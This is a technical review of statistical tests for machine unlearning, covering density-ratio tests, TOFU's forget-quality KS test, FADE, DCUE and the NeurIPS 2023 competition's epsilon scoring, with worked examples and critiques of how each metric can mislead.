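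The Hellinger distance, one of Kong and Alfeld's ASC statistics, has the same defect. It uses f(t) = (√t − 1)², for which f(r)/(1 + r) is the same at r and 1/r. In the Gaussian example, log r has mirror-image distributions under the two models, so the statistic has the same distribution under both hypotheses, and more samples would not help. Deletion usually changes the ratio less symmetrically, so the Hellinger statistic has some power, but LR is the safer choice.

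The ASC formula comes from *f-divergence estimation and two-sample homogeneity test under semiparametric density-ratio models* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama, 2010). They prove that, for two batches of equal size, dividing by 1 + r gives the most precise estimate of the divergence. The proof requires the slope of f at 1 to be zero, which holds for t·log t only after subtracting t − 1, the case c = −1. This is the condition that causes the trouble, but it is harmless in their test because they estimate the ratio afresh from the two batches being tested, so any difference between the batches changes the ratio itself. They also prove that, for small differences and a correct model of the ratio, the power of their test doesn't depend on f. That result doesn't carry over to Kong and Alfeld, who fix the ratio in advance.

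A tester who has samples from a retrained model could use Kanamori and colleagues' version directly as a two-sample test, comparing them with samples from the unlearned model. Its p-value formula is accurate only when the samples are fairly large. In their simulations with ten-dimensional data and a nominal rejection rate of 5%, the KL version rejected a true null hypothesis in 12% of runs for Gaussian data and 21% for heavy-tailed data with 100 observations per sample. With 1,200 observations per sample, the rates were 5% and 9%.

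### The kernel density experiments

To evaluate the framework, Kong and Alfeld draw R batches from each model, compute a statistic for every batch, and use the KS statistic to compare the resulting sets of values. They make three comparisons.

| Question | Values compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the estimated ratio accurate? | LR with r and LR with r̂, on batches from the original model | D near 0 |
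| Does the filtered model match retraining? | LR with r, on batches from the retrained and filtered models | D near 0 |
| Can the test tell the original from the retrained model? | LR with r̂, on batches from the original and retrained models | D near 1 |

The first two need the exact ratio, so Kong and Alfeld began with kernel density estimation, where it can be computed. The training set had N = 400 two-dimensional points, drawn from either eight Gaussian clusters on a circle or eight squares of a checkerboard. They deleted a random 10% to 50% of the points in four of the eight clusters or squares, or about 20 to 100 points. Each batch had m = 400 samples, and R was 250.

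The estimated ratio was accurate when the classifier used Gaussian bumps about as wide as the model's own. For a wide range of widths, the retrained model was hard to distinguish from the filtered model but easy to distinguish from the original. Deleting fewer points made the ratio easier to estimate but brought the original and retrained models closer together. LR separated them slightly better than ASC did, as expected from the calculation above. The checkerboard was slightly harder than the clusters.

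This setting favoured the estimator. Kong and Alfeld show that a classifier built from the same Gaussian bumps as the model, with double counting, recovers the density ratio exactly, so the accuracy near the matching width is partly a result of the design. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which lack this advantage, also worked but generally imitated retraining less well. Logistic regression was less effective in preliminary experiments.

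The comparison between the filtered and retrained models can also miss differences, because it reduces each sample to log r. Suppose the original and retrained models generate pairs of numbers and differ only in the mean of the first number, so the density ratio depends only on that number. An unlearned model could match the retrained model on the first number but shift the second by 5 standard deviations, and LR would still have the same distribution as for a retrained model. A small D means that the two models agree along the direction in which deletion changes the original, but it gives no evidence about damage in other directions, so the tester also needs a test on the samples themselves.

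A larger R doesn't make up for any of this either. The 5% critical value for D is 0.12 with R = 250 and would be 0.019 with R = 10,000, while D itself would approach a fixed value that depends on the models and on m. More batches, like more samples from a single model, can therefore make almost any difference statistically significant. The critical value doesn't apply to the first comparison, because Kong and Alfeld score the same batches with both ratios, so the two collections aren't independent.

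### The image experiments

For images, Kong and Alfeld used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A GAN produces samples but not their densities, so even a tester who retrains the model can't compute the exact likelihood ratio. The forget set was a random 10% to 40% of either the even-labeled or the odd-labeled images. In Fashion-MNIST, the labels are numbers that stand for types of clothing.

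Without the exact ratio, Kong and Alfeld checked the filtered model by classifying 50,000 generated images and comparing how often each label occurred. Over five random seeds, the filtered model's label frequencies were close to the retrained model's. This is fairly weak evidence of deletion, because a filter that randomly discarded images of even digits would produce the same frequencies without removing any influence of the particular images in the forget set.

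With 100 batches of 1,000 images from the original generator and 100 from the retrained one, the LR distributions on MNIST were clearly separate in most cases. On Fashion-MNIST they were well separated for some forget sets, such as 40% of a label group, but not obviously separate for others, such as 10%.

A rough calculation with the formulas above suggests why. Suppose retraining changes only the shares of even and odd labels the generator produces, which start out equal. Deleting 10% of the even-labelled images lowers their share from 50% to 47.4%, so r is 0.947 for even labels and 1.053 for odd ones. With 1,000 images per batch, the two LR distributions are about 1.7 standard deviations apart, and D is about 0.6. Deleting 40% lowers the even share to 37.5%, and the distributions are about 8 standard deviations apart, with almost no overlap. Even a perfect ratio would therefore leave a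 lot of overlap when 10% is deleted, and an imperfect one would leave more. Using batches of 4,000 images would double the separation.

| Share of even-labelled images deleted | Even labels after retraining | Separation with m = 1,000 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.4% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 37.5% | 8 | above 0.99 |

The MNIST results fit the calculation less well. Kong and Alfeld report that deleting more images did not increase the separation, whereas the calculation predicts a large increase. Something other than the deleted images may have contributed to the separation. Two GANs trained on the same data with different seeds could easily differ by two or three percentage points in the share of even digits they produce, which is as large as the whole effect of deleting 10%. Errors in the estimated ratio could also have contributed. Running the same comparison on two generators trained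 on the same data would help distinguish these explanations.

### Errors in the estimated ratio

Kong and Alfeld acknowledge that their framework becomes unstable on more complex datasets, because density ratios are harder to estimate in higher dimensions. Errors in the estimated ratio r̂ mostly reduce the test's power if the developer uses r̂ only as a test statistic, but the test becomes circular if the developer also uses the same r̂ to filter the model.

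Suppose the filtered model has density r̂(x)·p(x), where p is the original model's density and r̂ is scaled so that the product integrates to 1. The mean of log r̂ over the filtered model's samples is then the KL divergence of the filtered model from the original, which is never negative. Over the original model's samples, the mean is minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive. This is true for any r̂, so if a programming error made the filter remove odd digits instead of the requested even ones, the LR test with the same r̂ would still tend to reject "not deleted", and would almost always do so with large enough batches. The developer should therefore fit a separate ratio for the test or, better, test the filtered samples against samples from a model retrained without the deleted data.

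A classifier can also have a low average error and still let deleted material through. Block and colleagues prove that, for filters of this kind, the KL divergence of the retained data's distribution from the filtered model is at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the forget set's share of the training data and δ is the amount by which the classifier's average loss exceeds the best possible. This bound is very small for a good classifier. But the divergence averages over retained data, so it is insensitive to what the model does where retained data almost never occur, which may well be where a memorised record lies.

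They also construct a worst case, in which the forget and retain data don't overlap and the classifier makes errors only on the forget data. With γ = 1% and δ = 0.001, the original model generates forget-set material once in 100 samples, and the filtered model still does about once in 1,040, although the KL divergence is only about 0.001. Roughly 38% of 1,000-sample batches from the filtered model would contain none of this material.

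When the forget data occupy a narrower region, the density that remains there is higher. Block and colleagues therefore measure a separate forget error, the average difference between the filtered and the correct density over the forget data. In this construction, it equals the leftover probability multiplied by the peak density of the forget data, so it can be large no matter how small the KL divergence is. To reduce this error, they raise the original density to the power 1/T, with T above 1, before applying the filter. This flattens sharp peaks but also distorts the rest of the distribution, so T can't be too large.

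For a language model, both errors are averages over too many possible texts to compute. Block and colleagues note that evaluations therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as hypothesis tests that compare the unlearned model with a retrained one.

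## Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a language model's answers

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known hypothesis test of this kind for language models. It reduces each question about the deleted data to one number, the truth ratio, and uses a KS test to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios with a retrained model's. The paper calls the p-value forget quality, and many later papers rank unlearning methods by it.

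### The TOFU benchmark

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from this dataset. GPT-4's early drafts were repetitive, with most authors born in the 1970s and many book titles containing "echoes" or "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, which also makes the facts harder to guess.

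The original model is a public language model, such as Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on all 4,000 question-answer pairs. The retrained model is the same public model fine-tuned on the retain set only, so retraining repeats the fine-tuning but not the pretraining, which takes far more compute. The benchmark has three forget sets, containing 2, 10 and 20 authors (40, 200 and 400 questions, or 1%, 5% and 10% of the data).

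For each question, GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in a similar format. One question asks which genre the author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrase says historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers says romance. The truth ratio is

R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over the five wrong answers) / P(paraphrase)^(1/length)

where P is the probability the model gives to an answer after reading the question, and length is the number of tokens (word fragments) in that answer. Taking the power 1/length gives an average probability per token, so that long answers don't look unlikely merely because they are long. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

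Suppose the paraphrase has 12 tokens and the original model gives it a probability of 0.000244, which is 0.5 per token. The wrong answers have per-token probabilities of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, which average 0.25, so the truth ratio is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. A retrained model might assign nearly equal per-token probabilities to the right and wrong answers, with 0.30 for the paraphrase and an average of 0.26 for the wrong answers, giving a truth ratio of 0.87.

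Other papers have changed the formula. *Replay What Matters* (2026) takes the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities. If four wrong answers have 0.05 per token and the fifth has 0.80, the ordinary average is 0.20 but the geometric mean is 0.09, so the truth ratio falls by more than half. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code base for unlearning benchmarks, divides the paraphrase's probability by the sum of the right and wrong probabilities. If the wrong answers are averaged as they are in R, this equals 1/(1 + R), which reverses the order of the values and leaves the KS statistic unchanged. A geometric mean can change the order in other ways, which can change the test result.

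### The test and its calibration

The test follows the item design, with one truth ratio per forget-set question from each model. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. Some papers report its base-10 logarithm, so 0 is the best possible score.

The main advantage of forget quality is that it needs only one retrained model. The 2023 competition needed hundreds of unlearned models and hundreds of retrained ones, which Maini and colleagues consider infeasible for language models. They chose the KS test over a t-test or a Wilcoxon test because those compare only the centres of the distributions. An unlearning method that pushed half of the truth ratios too high and half too low could leave the average unchanged, but the KS test could still detect the difference. They also rejected raw answer probabilities, because these can vary between retrained models that differ only in their seeds.

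Dorna and colleagues provide some independent support for the truth ratio, though they evaluated it without the KS test. They trained 30 models on the forget-set facts in various formats and 30 on similar data without those facts, then checked how well each of 12 metrics separated the two groups. The truth ratio did best, correctly ranking a random pair of models, one from each group, 95% of the time. It did much worse when they trained unlearned models on the forget set again, which a later section covers.

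Maini and colleagues illustrate the test with three p-values, but their figure and their appendix attach the same numbers to different comparisons.

| p-value | Comparison according to the figure | Comparison according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, both trained on the 90% retain set and scored on it | The original model and one trained on 99% of the data, scored on retained data |
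| 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | One retrained model's truth ratios on the retain set and on the forget set | The original and retrained models, scored on the 10% forget set |
| 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | The original and retrained models, scored on the 10% forget set | A model with random weights and the retrained model, scored on the 10% forget set |

On either account, the test easily distinguishes the original model from the retrained one. The control compared models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, using only questions that neither model in a pair had seen. The p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. These models differ in their training data, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

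### Results from 2024 to 2026

Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget-set answers, but none worked well. With the 1% forget set, forget quality never exceeded 0.01 on Llama-2-7B. With larger forget sets, some models reached high p-values but were no longer usable, and one answer from an unlearned model ended in "running running running".

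A broken model can pass the test because it may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, which makes its truth ratios resemble a retrained model's. TOFU therefore pairs forget quality with model utility, a harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts. If any of the nine is close to zero, so is the utility. The unlearning method RMU pushes a model's internal activations towards a random vector. In tests by Block and colleagues, a model unlearned with RMU had a utility of zero on the 5% forget set but an average forget quality of 0.53.

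Newer methods score much higher than the 2024 baselines. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model, and SimNPO lowers it without using the original for comparison. Block and colleagues compared both with their own method, Temper-Then-Tilt, on Llama 3.1 8B. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) gives results for Llama 3.2 3B, including results for a newer method, LLM Beliefs.

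| Method | Block and colleagues, 5% | Block and colleagues, 10% | *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, 5% | *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| SimNPO | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Temper-Then-Tilt | 0.91 | 0.67 | – | – |
| LLM Beliefs (best version) | – | – | 0.74 | 0.80 |

With the 10% forget set, SimNPO beats NPO by a wide margin in one evaluation and loses by a wide margin in the other. The evaluations used models of different sizes, but tuning may matter as much as size. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) warns that baseline results are unusually sensitive to settings and that numbers from different papers aren't always comparable. Its main example is RMU, which came second in that paper's comparison, on a different score, after a search selected layer 4 of the network.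 Block and colleagues searched only from layer 8 upwards, which may help explain why their RMU models were useless.

Some papers don't use the KS test at all. *KUDA* (2026) evaluates models on TOFU using "forget efficacy", which combines several scores for the model's answers to forget-set questions. The code for SOUL, an unlearning method based on second-order optimisation, used the name "forget quality" for a different comparison from TOFU's, as LetheSec pointed out in a GitHub post, *About the evaluation metric of Forget Quality*. It compared the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the same model's truth ratios on the retain set, and treated a larger difference as better. This comparison didn't involve a retrained model, and a retrained model's own result would depend on how hard the two sets of questions are. When LetheSec scored four of the SOUL models by TOFU's definition,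 the p-values were between 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. One of these models gave the forget-set answers an average probability of 0.71, and another gave them only 0.00005. Their KS statistics were 0.36 and 0.33, so suppressing the answers had brought the second model hardly any closer to the retrained one.

### Why the p-value is a poor score

The p-value depends on the sample size as well as on the KS statistic D. A D of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 with 40 questions, 0.0007 with 200 and 0.0000002 with 400. The same discrepancy therefore passes the test when the developer deletes two authors (40 questions) but fails when the developer deletes twenty (400 questions). At the 5% level, the test rejects only when D exceeds about 0.30 with 40 questions, 0.14 with 200 and 0.10 with 400.

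The effect is visible in Maini and colleagues' appendix, which compares retrained models with the original model and with the public base model before any fine-tuning. They report only p-values, but for a known number of questions, each p-value corresponds to a particular D.

| Forget set | Questions | Original against retrained | Base against retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | p = 0.0005, D = 0.45 | p = 0.17, D = 0.25 |
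| 5% | 200 | p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, D = 0.41 | p = 0.030, D = 0.15 |
| 10% | 300 | p = 1 × 10⁻¹⁹, D = 0.38 | p = 0.0031, D = 0.15 |

The original model has had nothing removed, so its score should be equally bad in every row. But its p-value is by far the highest for the 1% forget set, even though D is largest there.

The last row uses 300 questions because the published p-values match 300 questions, not 400. The KS statistics in LetheSec's post are also all multiples of 1/300. Block and colleagues' p-values, which come from the newer OpenUnlearning code, match 400 questions. With D = 0.1, the p-value is 0.10 for 300 questions and 0.04 for 400, so a model could pass under the older code and fail under the newer code.

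Comparing p-values is also misleading when the forget set is the same. If the null hypothesis is true and the samples are independent, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the p-value would average 0.5 under perfect deletion. P-values can be higher in TOFU because both models answer the same questions, but 0.9 is still not better evidence of deletion than 0.6. With 200 questions, the largest gap between the two curves is 11/200 for a p-value of 0.92 and 10/200 for 0.97, a difference of one question.

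Averaging p-values across seeds can also hide a failure. On the 10% forget set, Block and colleagues got p-values of 0.967, 0.003, 0.641, 0.700 and 0.367 for SimNPO's five seeds. The average of 0.54 would pass, but the model with a p-value of 0.003 clearly failed. D ranges from 0.035 to 0.13 across the seeds. If a paper reported D for every seed, along with the number of questions, readers could compare methods across forget sets. Showing that D is small enough to ignore requires a different test, described in a later section.

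### Related questions and a single retrained model

The KS formula assumes independent observations, but TOFU has 20 questions about each author. If one model guesses from an author's name that the author grew up in Kuwait, that guess may affect its answers about birthplace, language and literary influences. Differences between two models therefore tend to cluster by author. If the differences for the same author had a correlation of 0.1, an average over 400 questions would be only as precise as one over 400/(1 + 19 · 0.1), or about 138, independent questions. A D of 0.1 has a p-value of 0.04 with 400 questions and about 0.5 with 138, so ignoring the clustering makes p-values too low. Scoring both models on the same questions has the opposite effect, and one can't say whether the published p-values are too low or too high without measuring both effects.

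A permutation test at the author level deals with both problems. For each author, the tester either swaps the two models' whole sets of 20 truth ratios or leaves them alone, and computes D for every combination of these choices. The p-value is the share of combinations that give a D at least as large as the observed one. There are about a million combinations with 20 authors but only four with two. Swapping both authors gives the same D as swapping neither, so with two authors the p-value can never be below 0.5. The 1% forget set has 40 questions but only two authors, so this test can't reject at any usual significance level.

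Even with this correction, the result applies to only one retrained model. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) retrained three models with different seeds and asked each about the profession of one deleted author's father. The log-probabilities of the answer "a professional videographer" were −1.2, −2.8 and −6.4, so the highest probability was about 180 times the lowest. An unlearned model could pass the test against one of the three and fail against the others. Because fine-tuning a small model on TOFU is quick, testers can usually retrain several models and should report the result for each.

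### Stopping when the p-value peaks

As unlearning gets stronger, the truth ratios typically move from the original model's values towards the retrained model's and then past them, so forget quality rises and then falls. In Block and colleagues' method, T is the strength of the flattening step. On the 5% forget set, the method's average forget quality was 0.00 at T = 1, 0.59 at T = 2, 0.91 at T = 2.5 and 0.46 at T = 3. For some of the methods in the original TOFU experiments, forget quality also rose sharply and then fell as training continued.

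A developer who computes forget quality after every pass can stop unlearning when it peaks, but that choice depends on the retrained model. In a real deletion, a developer who had a retrained model would not need an unlearned one. Dorna and colleagues therefore tuned every method without using the retrained model. Tuned this way, gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, forgot far too much. On a scale where 0 is the original model's score, it reached 0.97, while a retrained model scored 0.31.

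Choosing the checkpoint where forget quality peaks also makes the final p-value too favourable. If a flawed method had a 20% chance of passing at each of ten independent checkpoints, the chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real checkpoints are closely related, so the inflation is smaller but still present. Block and colleagues chose every method's settings to maximise forget quality on two seeds, then included those seeds among the five in the published averages. A fairer procedure would choose the stopping point with one retrained model and half of the deleted authors, then run the test with a different retrained model and the other half.

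### The choice of reference answers

Cho and colleagues object that forget quality depends on which answers are scored. They used gradient ascent to remove the 1% forget set from Llama 3.1 8B. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, but the model still reproduced some of the deleted answers word for word. When they scored the original answers instead of the paraphrases, forget quality fell to −31.05.

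The size of that last number is puzzling because it can't come from an exact test on 40 questions per model, where even complete separation has a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³, or −22.7 on this scale. The word-for-word answers are still strong evidence by themselves. The truth ratio deliberately leaves out the training wording, so it can miss a model that has kept exactly that wording. Retained wording is the main concern if the deleted text is private or copyrighted.

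This example is a stronger argument against using the test's p-value as a score than against the test itself. The test did reject the model, since a forget quality of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000009. The result would mislead only someone who took the improvement from −20.73 as a sign of success.

### FADE

As an alternative, Cho and colleagues propose Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), which uses answers that the models generate themselves. For each question, the tester samples 100 answers from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned model, then computes the log-probability of every answer under both. FADE is

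(average of log(P_retrained/P_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers) + (average of log(P_unlearned/P_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers)

FADE estimates the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Suppose a retrained model guesses that an author's father was a dermatologist, a photographer or an accountant with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an unlearned model gives the same guesses with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The two terms are 0.86 and 0.84, so FADE is 1.70. Both terms are needed because the retrained model's answers alone would rarely include an odd answer that only the unlearned model gives.

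Cho and colleagues tested five methods on TOFU with three seeds, using the FADE between independently retrained models as the baseline. No method came close to it. NPO and a related method that trains the model to prefer refusals levelled off far above the baseline, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away as unlearning continued. Inverted hinge loss had nearly perfect forget quality on the 10% forget set, but the model typically answered the question about the father's profession by repeating "the". The refusal-trained model sometimes declined to answer that question, but its likely answers also included the deleted fact, "civil engineer".

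Image generators trained to forget an artist's style showed the same pattern. For Monet, the FADE was 0.27 between two retrained models and 84 between the original model and a retrained one. After unlearning, it was between 172 and 335, even though a classifier failed to recognise Monet's style in at least 99% of images from two of the four methods. Given the unfamiliar name, retrained models produced images in a consistent but wrong style, while those two methods produced images with no particular style. The image results are approximate because calculating the exact probability of an image takes too much computation. The approximation assumes that the error in a standard bound on that probability is similar for both models, but unlearning could easily make those errors differ.

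FADE detects failures that a fixed list of answers misses, but a large value doesn't mean the model retains much of the deleted data. One model unlearned by gradient ascent assigned ordinary guesses about the father's profession log-probabilities of around −1,800, compared with −1 to −10 for retrained models. Values this extreme mostly measure how badly the model's language has broken down. The original model, which retains every deleted fact, can have a lower FADE because its sentences are still fluent. FADE also has no p-value and still requires a retrained model.

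### DCUE

Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, try to remove that requirement. Their method, Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE), replaces the retrained model with the public base model. It works as follows:

1. A language model picks out the core words of each right answer, such as "civil engineer". In a manual check of 200 forget-set answers, 97% of the selections were correct.
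2. The tester records the probability that the unlearned model and the base model give to each core token.
3. The tester computes the KS statistic between the two models on the forget set, D_forget, and on a validation set of similar questions that were not used in fine-tuning, D_validation.
4. The corrected statistic is D_forget − D_validation, or zero if that is negative. The KS formula converts it into a p-value.

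Some correction is necessary because two models can differ on the forget set even when neither was trained on the deleted authors. In the TOFU appendix, comparing the base model with the retrained model gives p-values of 0.030 and 0.0031 on the two larger forget sets. Fine-tuning on the other authors teaches the retrained model the style of the answers, which changes its probabilities even for authors it wasn't trained on. D_validation is meant to measure this general effect.

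The trouble is that KS statistics don't subtract in this way. If D_validation correctly measures the distance between the base and retrained models, the triangle inequality guarantees only that

D(retrained, unlearned) ≥ D_forget − D_validation

so DCUE uses the smallest value that the true statistic could have. The true value can be much larger. Suppose unlearning wrecks a model so thoroughly that it gives almost no probability to the core words of any answer. Both D_forget and D_validation might then be 0.8. The corrected statistic is zero and the p-value is 1, a perfect score, while a direct comparison with a retrained model would reject emphatically.

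Miao and colleagues' validation couldn't reveal this problem. They compared DCUE with the direct test on 100 random validation sets, using both the original and the retrained model. The results agreed in all but one of 200 runs for Phi-1.5 and in every run for Llama-2-7B. But these two models are the easiest cases, because the right p-value is close to 0 or 1. The validation didn't include any approximately unlearned models.

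They then scored six unlearning methods, and all did badly. With the largest forget set and Llama-2-7B, the original model scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁵¹ and the best method, SimNPO, scored 2.7 × 10⁻⁴². Miao and colleagues present this as an improvement of nearly 700 million times, but by the KS formula the corrected statistic is only about 9% smaller. Such low scores suggest that the models still know the deleted facts, since the correction is biased towards passing models. A high DCUE score is much weaker evidence that a model has forgotten them, and the tester should at least check that the model still answers the validation questions about as well as it did before unlearning.

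## Comparing many unlearned models with many retrained ones

TOFU's test compares a single pair of models, but checking the (ε, δ) guarantee directly requires many models of each kind. In the 2023 NeurIPS competition, the organisers did this for entries from 1,121 teams. They estimated ε from how well simple rules could tell unlearned models from retrained ones.

### How the competition score works

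The original model sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups. The forget set held about 2% of the training images, and nobody had images in both the forget set and the retain set. The organisers published the scoring method in the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), but kept the exact rules secret until the end so that nobody could design an entry around them. The procedure has five steps:

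1. Train N retrained models with different seeds, and run the deletion method N times to produce N unlearned models.
2. Show every model the same forget-set image and record p, the probability it gives to the correct age group. Rescale this to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1.
3. Try many rules for guessing from this number whether a model is unlearned or retrained. A one-threshold rule assigns every value above a cut-off to the kind of model with the larger median. A two-threshold rule assigns every value between two cut-offs to the kind with the narrower distribution.
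4. Convert each rule's error rates into an estimate of ε, and keep the largest estimate.
5. Convert that ε into points, repeat for every image in the forget set, and average the points. The average is the competition score.

Triantafillou and colleagues found the two-threshold rules important because unlearned and retrained models sometimes have similar typical values but very different spreads, and no single cut-off can then separate them well.

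The formula in step 4 follows from the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning. Let a be the share of retrained models that a rule wrongly calls unlearned, and b the share of unlearned models that it wrongly calls retrained. The rule then says "unlearned" for a share 1 − b of the unlearned models and a share a of the retrained ones. Under the guarantee, 1 − b can be at most e^ε · a + δ, so ε must be at least log((1 − δ − b)/a). Applying the same argument to the models that the rule calls retrained gives a second lower limit, and the estimate is the larger of the two:

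ε̂ = max{ log((1 − δ − b)/a), log((1 − δ − a)/b) }

The table applies this to one image, with 512 models of each kind and δ = 0.

| Rule | Retrained models called unlearned | Unlearned models called retrained | The two logarithms | ε̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 128 (a = 0.25) | 192 (b = 0.375) | log 2.5 and log 2 | 0.92 |
| Two thresholds | 32 (a = 0.0625) | 352 (b = 0.6875) | log 5 and log 1.36 | 1.61 |

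The two-threshold rule makes more errors in total, but a value between its cut-offs is five times as likely to come from an unlearned model as from a retrained one. The image's ε is therefore 1.61.

An ε below 0.5 earns 1 point, and the points halve with each further 0.5, so an ε between 0.5 and 1 earns 0.5 points and this image earns 0.125. The points equal 2/2ⁿ, where n is the bin number, starting from 1. Triantafillou and colleagues print a formula for n that starts from 0, which would double every score without changing the ranking.

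The organisers considered using the largest ε in the forget set instead, but worried that this would be too pessimistic and would barely distinguish between methods. The average, however, can hide complete failures on individual images. A method that deletes half of the images perfectly and leaves the other half completely recognisable can score 0.5, the same as a method with an ε of 0.7 on every image, even though the first method is much worse for the people in the recognisable half.

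For the final ranking, the organisers multiplied each entry's competition score by two ratios. Each ratio was the unlearned models' accuracy divided by the retrained models' accuracy, one on the retain set and the other on a test set. One entry, called Sebastian, reset the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitudes and then trained on the retain set. Of the methods that Triantafillou and colleagues analysed, it had the highest competition score, but the adjustment also reduced its score the most.

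### How far the rankings depend on the set-up

The competition used N = 512 and computed each score once. For their later analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues raised N to 1,024 and repeated the calculation up to 20 times to obtain confidence intervals. They compared four ways of supplying the models:

| Set-up | Original models trained | Retrained models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh models for each of 20 repeats | 20,480 | 20,480 |
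| Resampling with replacement from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| The same models in every repeat, with unlearning run afresh | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| As above, but with a single original model | 1 | 1,024 |

The ranking of the methods was stable across the first three set-ups. The last set-up, which the competition used, gave too low a score to an entry called Fanchuan. It adds no noise of its own, so its runs from one original model probably resemble each other more than runs from different originals would. A narrow cluster is easy to tell from the wider spread of retrained models, even if the method would cover that spread when given varied originals. Reusing the same thousand or so models is therefore a reasonable way to save computation when comparing methods, but reusing a single original model can lower a method's score just because it is deterministic. The confidence intervals from reused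 models also leave out the variation from training those models.

Several competition entries scored higher than five established methods. Entrants had an advantage because they could improve their code against a public leaderboard that used this score, although Triantafillou and colleagues tuned the established methods on the same score. On a second dataset of handwritten characters, with little or no further tuning, only some of the entries still scored higher.

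Methods with similar accuracy gaps can have very different competition scores, but plain fine-tuning on the retain set did badly on both measures. Its accuracy on the forget set was 93.6%, compared with 85.6% after retraining. The competition score also averages over images with very different results. Some images had an ε close to the maximum for all twelve methods, and the images that were hardest to delete were largely different for the two entries with the best scores.

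### Chance differences and the largest measurable epsilon

Because the procedure keeps the largest ε from many rules, it can indicate a difference where none exists. Suppose a deletion method is perfect, so that the values from 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models come from one distribution. Each of the highest values is then equally likely to come from either kind of model. If four of the five highest come from unlearned models, a cut-off just below those five values gives an ε of log 4, or 1.39, based on only five of the 1,024 models.

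Such accidents are common. If the search tries every cut-off, one-threshold rules alone give an ε of at least 0.69 about 84% of the time and at least 1.39 about 36% of the time. A perfect method would then have an average competition score below 0.5, although the nominal maximum is 1. Trying fewer cut-offs reduces the bias, and so does skipping those with only a few models on one side. The organisers discarded a rule if exactly one of its two error rates was zero, but this doesn't exclude four models against one. A tester can find out what perfect deletion would score by running the whole procedure on two groups of retrained models.

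The bias disappears if the tester chooses the rule on one set of models and measures its error rates on another. Triantafillou and colleagues tried this with 1,024 models of each kind for each step. As expected, the scores rose, but only moderately, and the ranking didn't change. Using fewer models in the second step also made little difference. But they had to smooth the second set of values, because a rule chosen on other models often had an error rate of exactly zero, for which the formula has no finite value. Smoothing adds probability to the tails of both distributions, so these results don't show what the raw error rates would have given.

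The number of models also limits the largest finite ε that can be measured. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the formula gives at most log 511, or 6.24. This is why the organisers stopped their bins at 6.5. Their procedure assigns an infinite ε to a rule that makes no errors, but seeing no errors with 512 models of each kind doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero.

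An exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval deals with this. Its upper limit is the largest error rate at which the tester would still have a 2.5% chance of seeing so few errors. With no errors in n models, the limit u satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.025. For n = 512, u is 0.0072. Using this limit for both error rates in the formula for ε gives log(0.9928/0.0072), or 4.9. Since each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, the tester can be 95% confident that the true ε is at least 4.9. With this many models, the tester can't support a higher figure at that confidence level, however different the unlearned and retrained models are.

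| Models of each kind | Largest finite estimate | 95% lower bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 512 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,024 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 10.2 |

When a rule does make errors, the interval lowers the result in the same way. For the two-threshold rule in the worked example, the upper limits are about 0.087 for a and 0.727 for b, so the estimate of 1.61 becomes a lower bound of about 1.14. This bound is valid only if the tester chose the thresholds on other models, and it covers only one image. To report the largest bound among 500 images with 95% confidence, the tester has to divide the remaining 5% by 500, which reduces the largest bound that 512 models can support from 4.9 to about 3.9.

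The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition document describes bounds of this kind, but says that, for efficiency, the organisers would mainly use the raw estimates and might compute bounds for the top entries. Raw estimates may be adequate for ranking methods that all fall well short of retraining, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a method's ε is above or below a particular value.

### Attacks on individual examples

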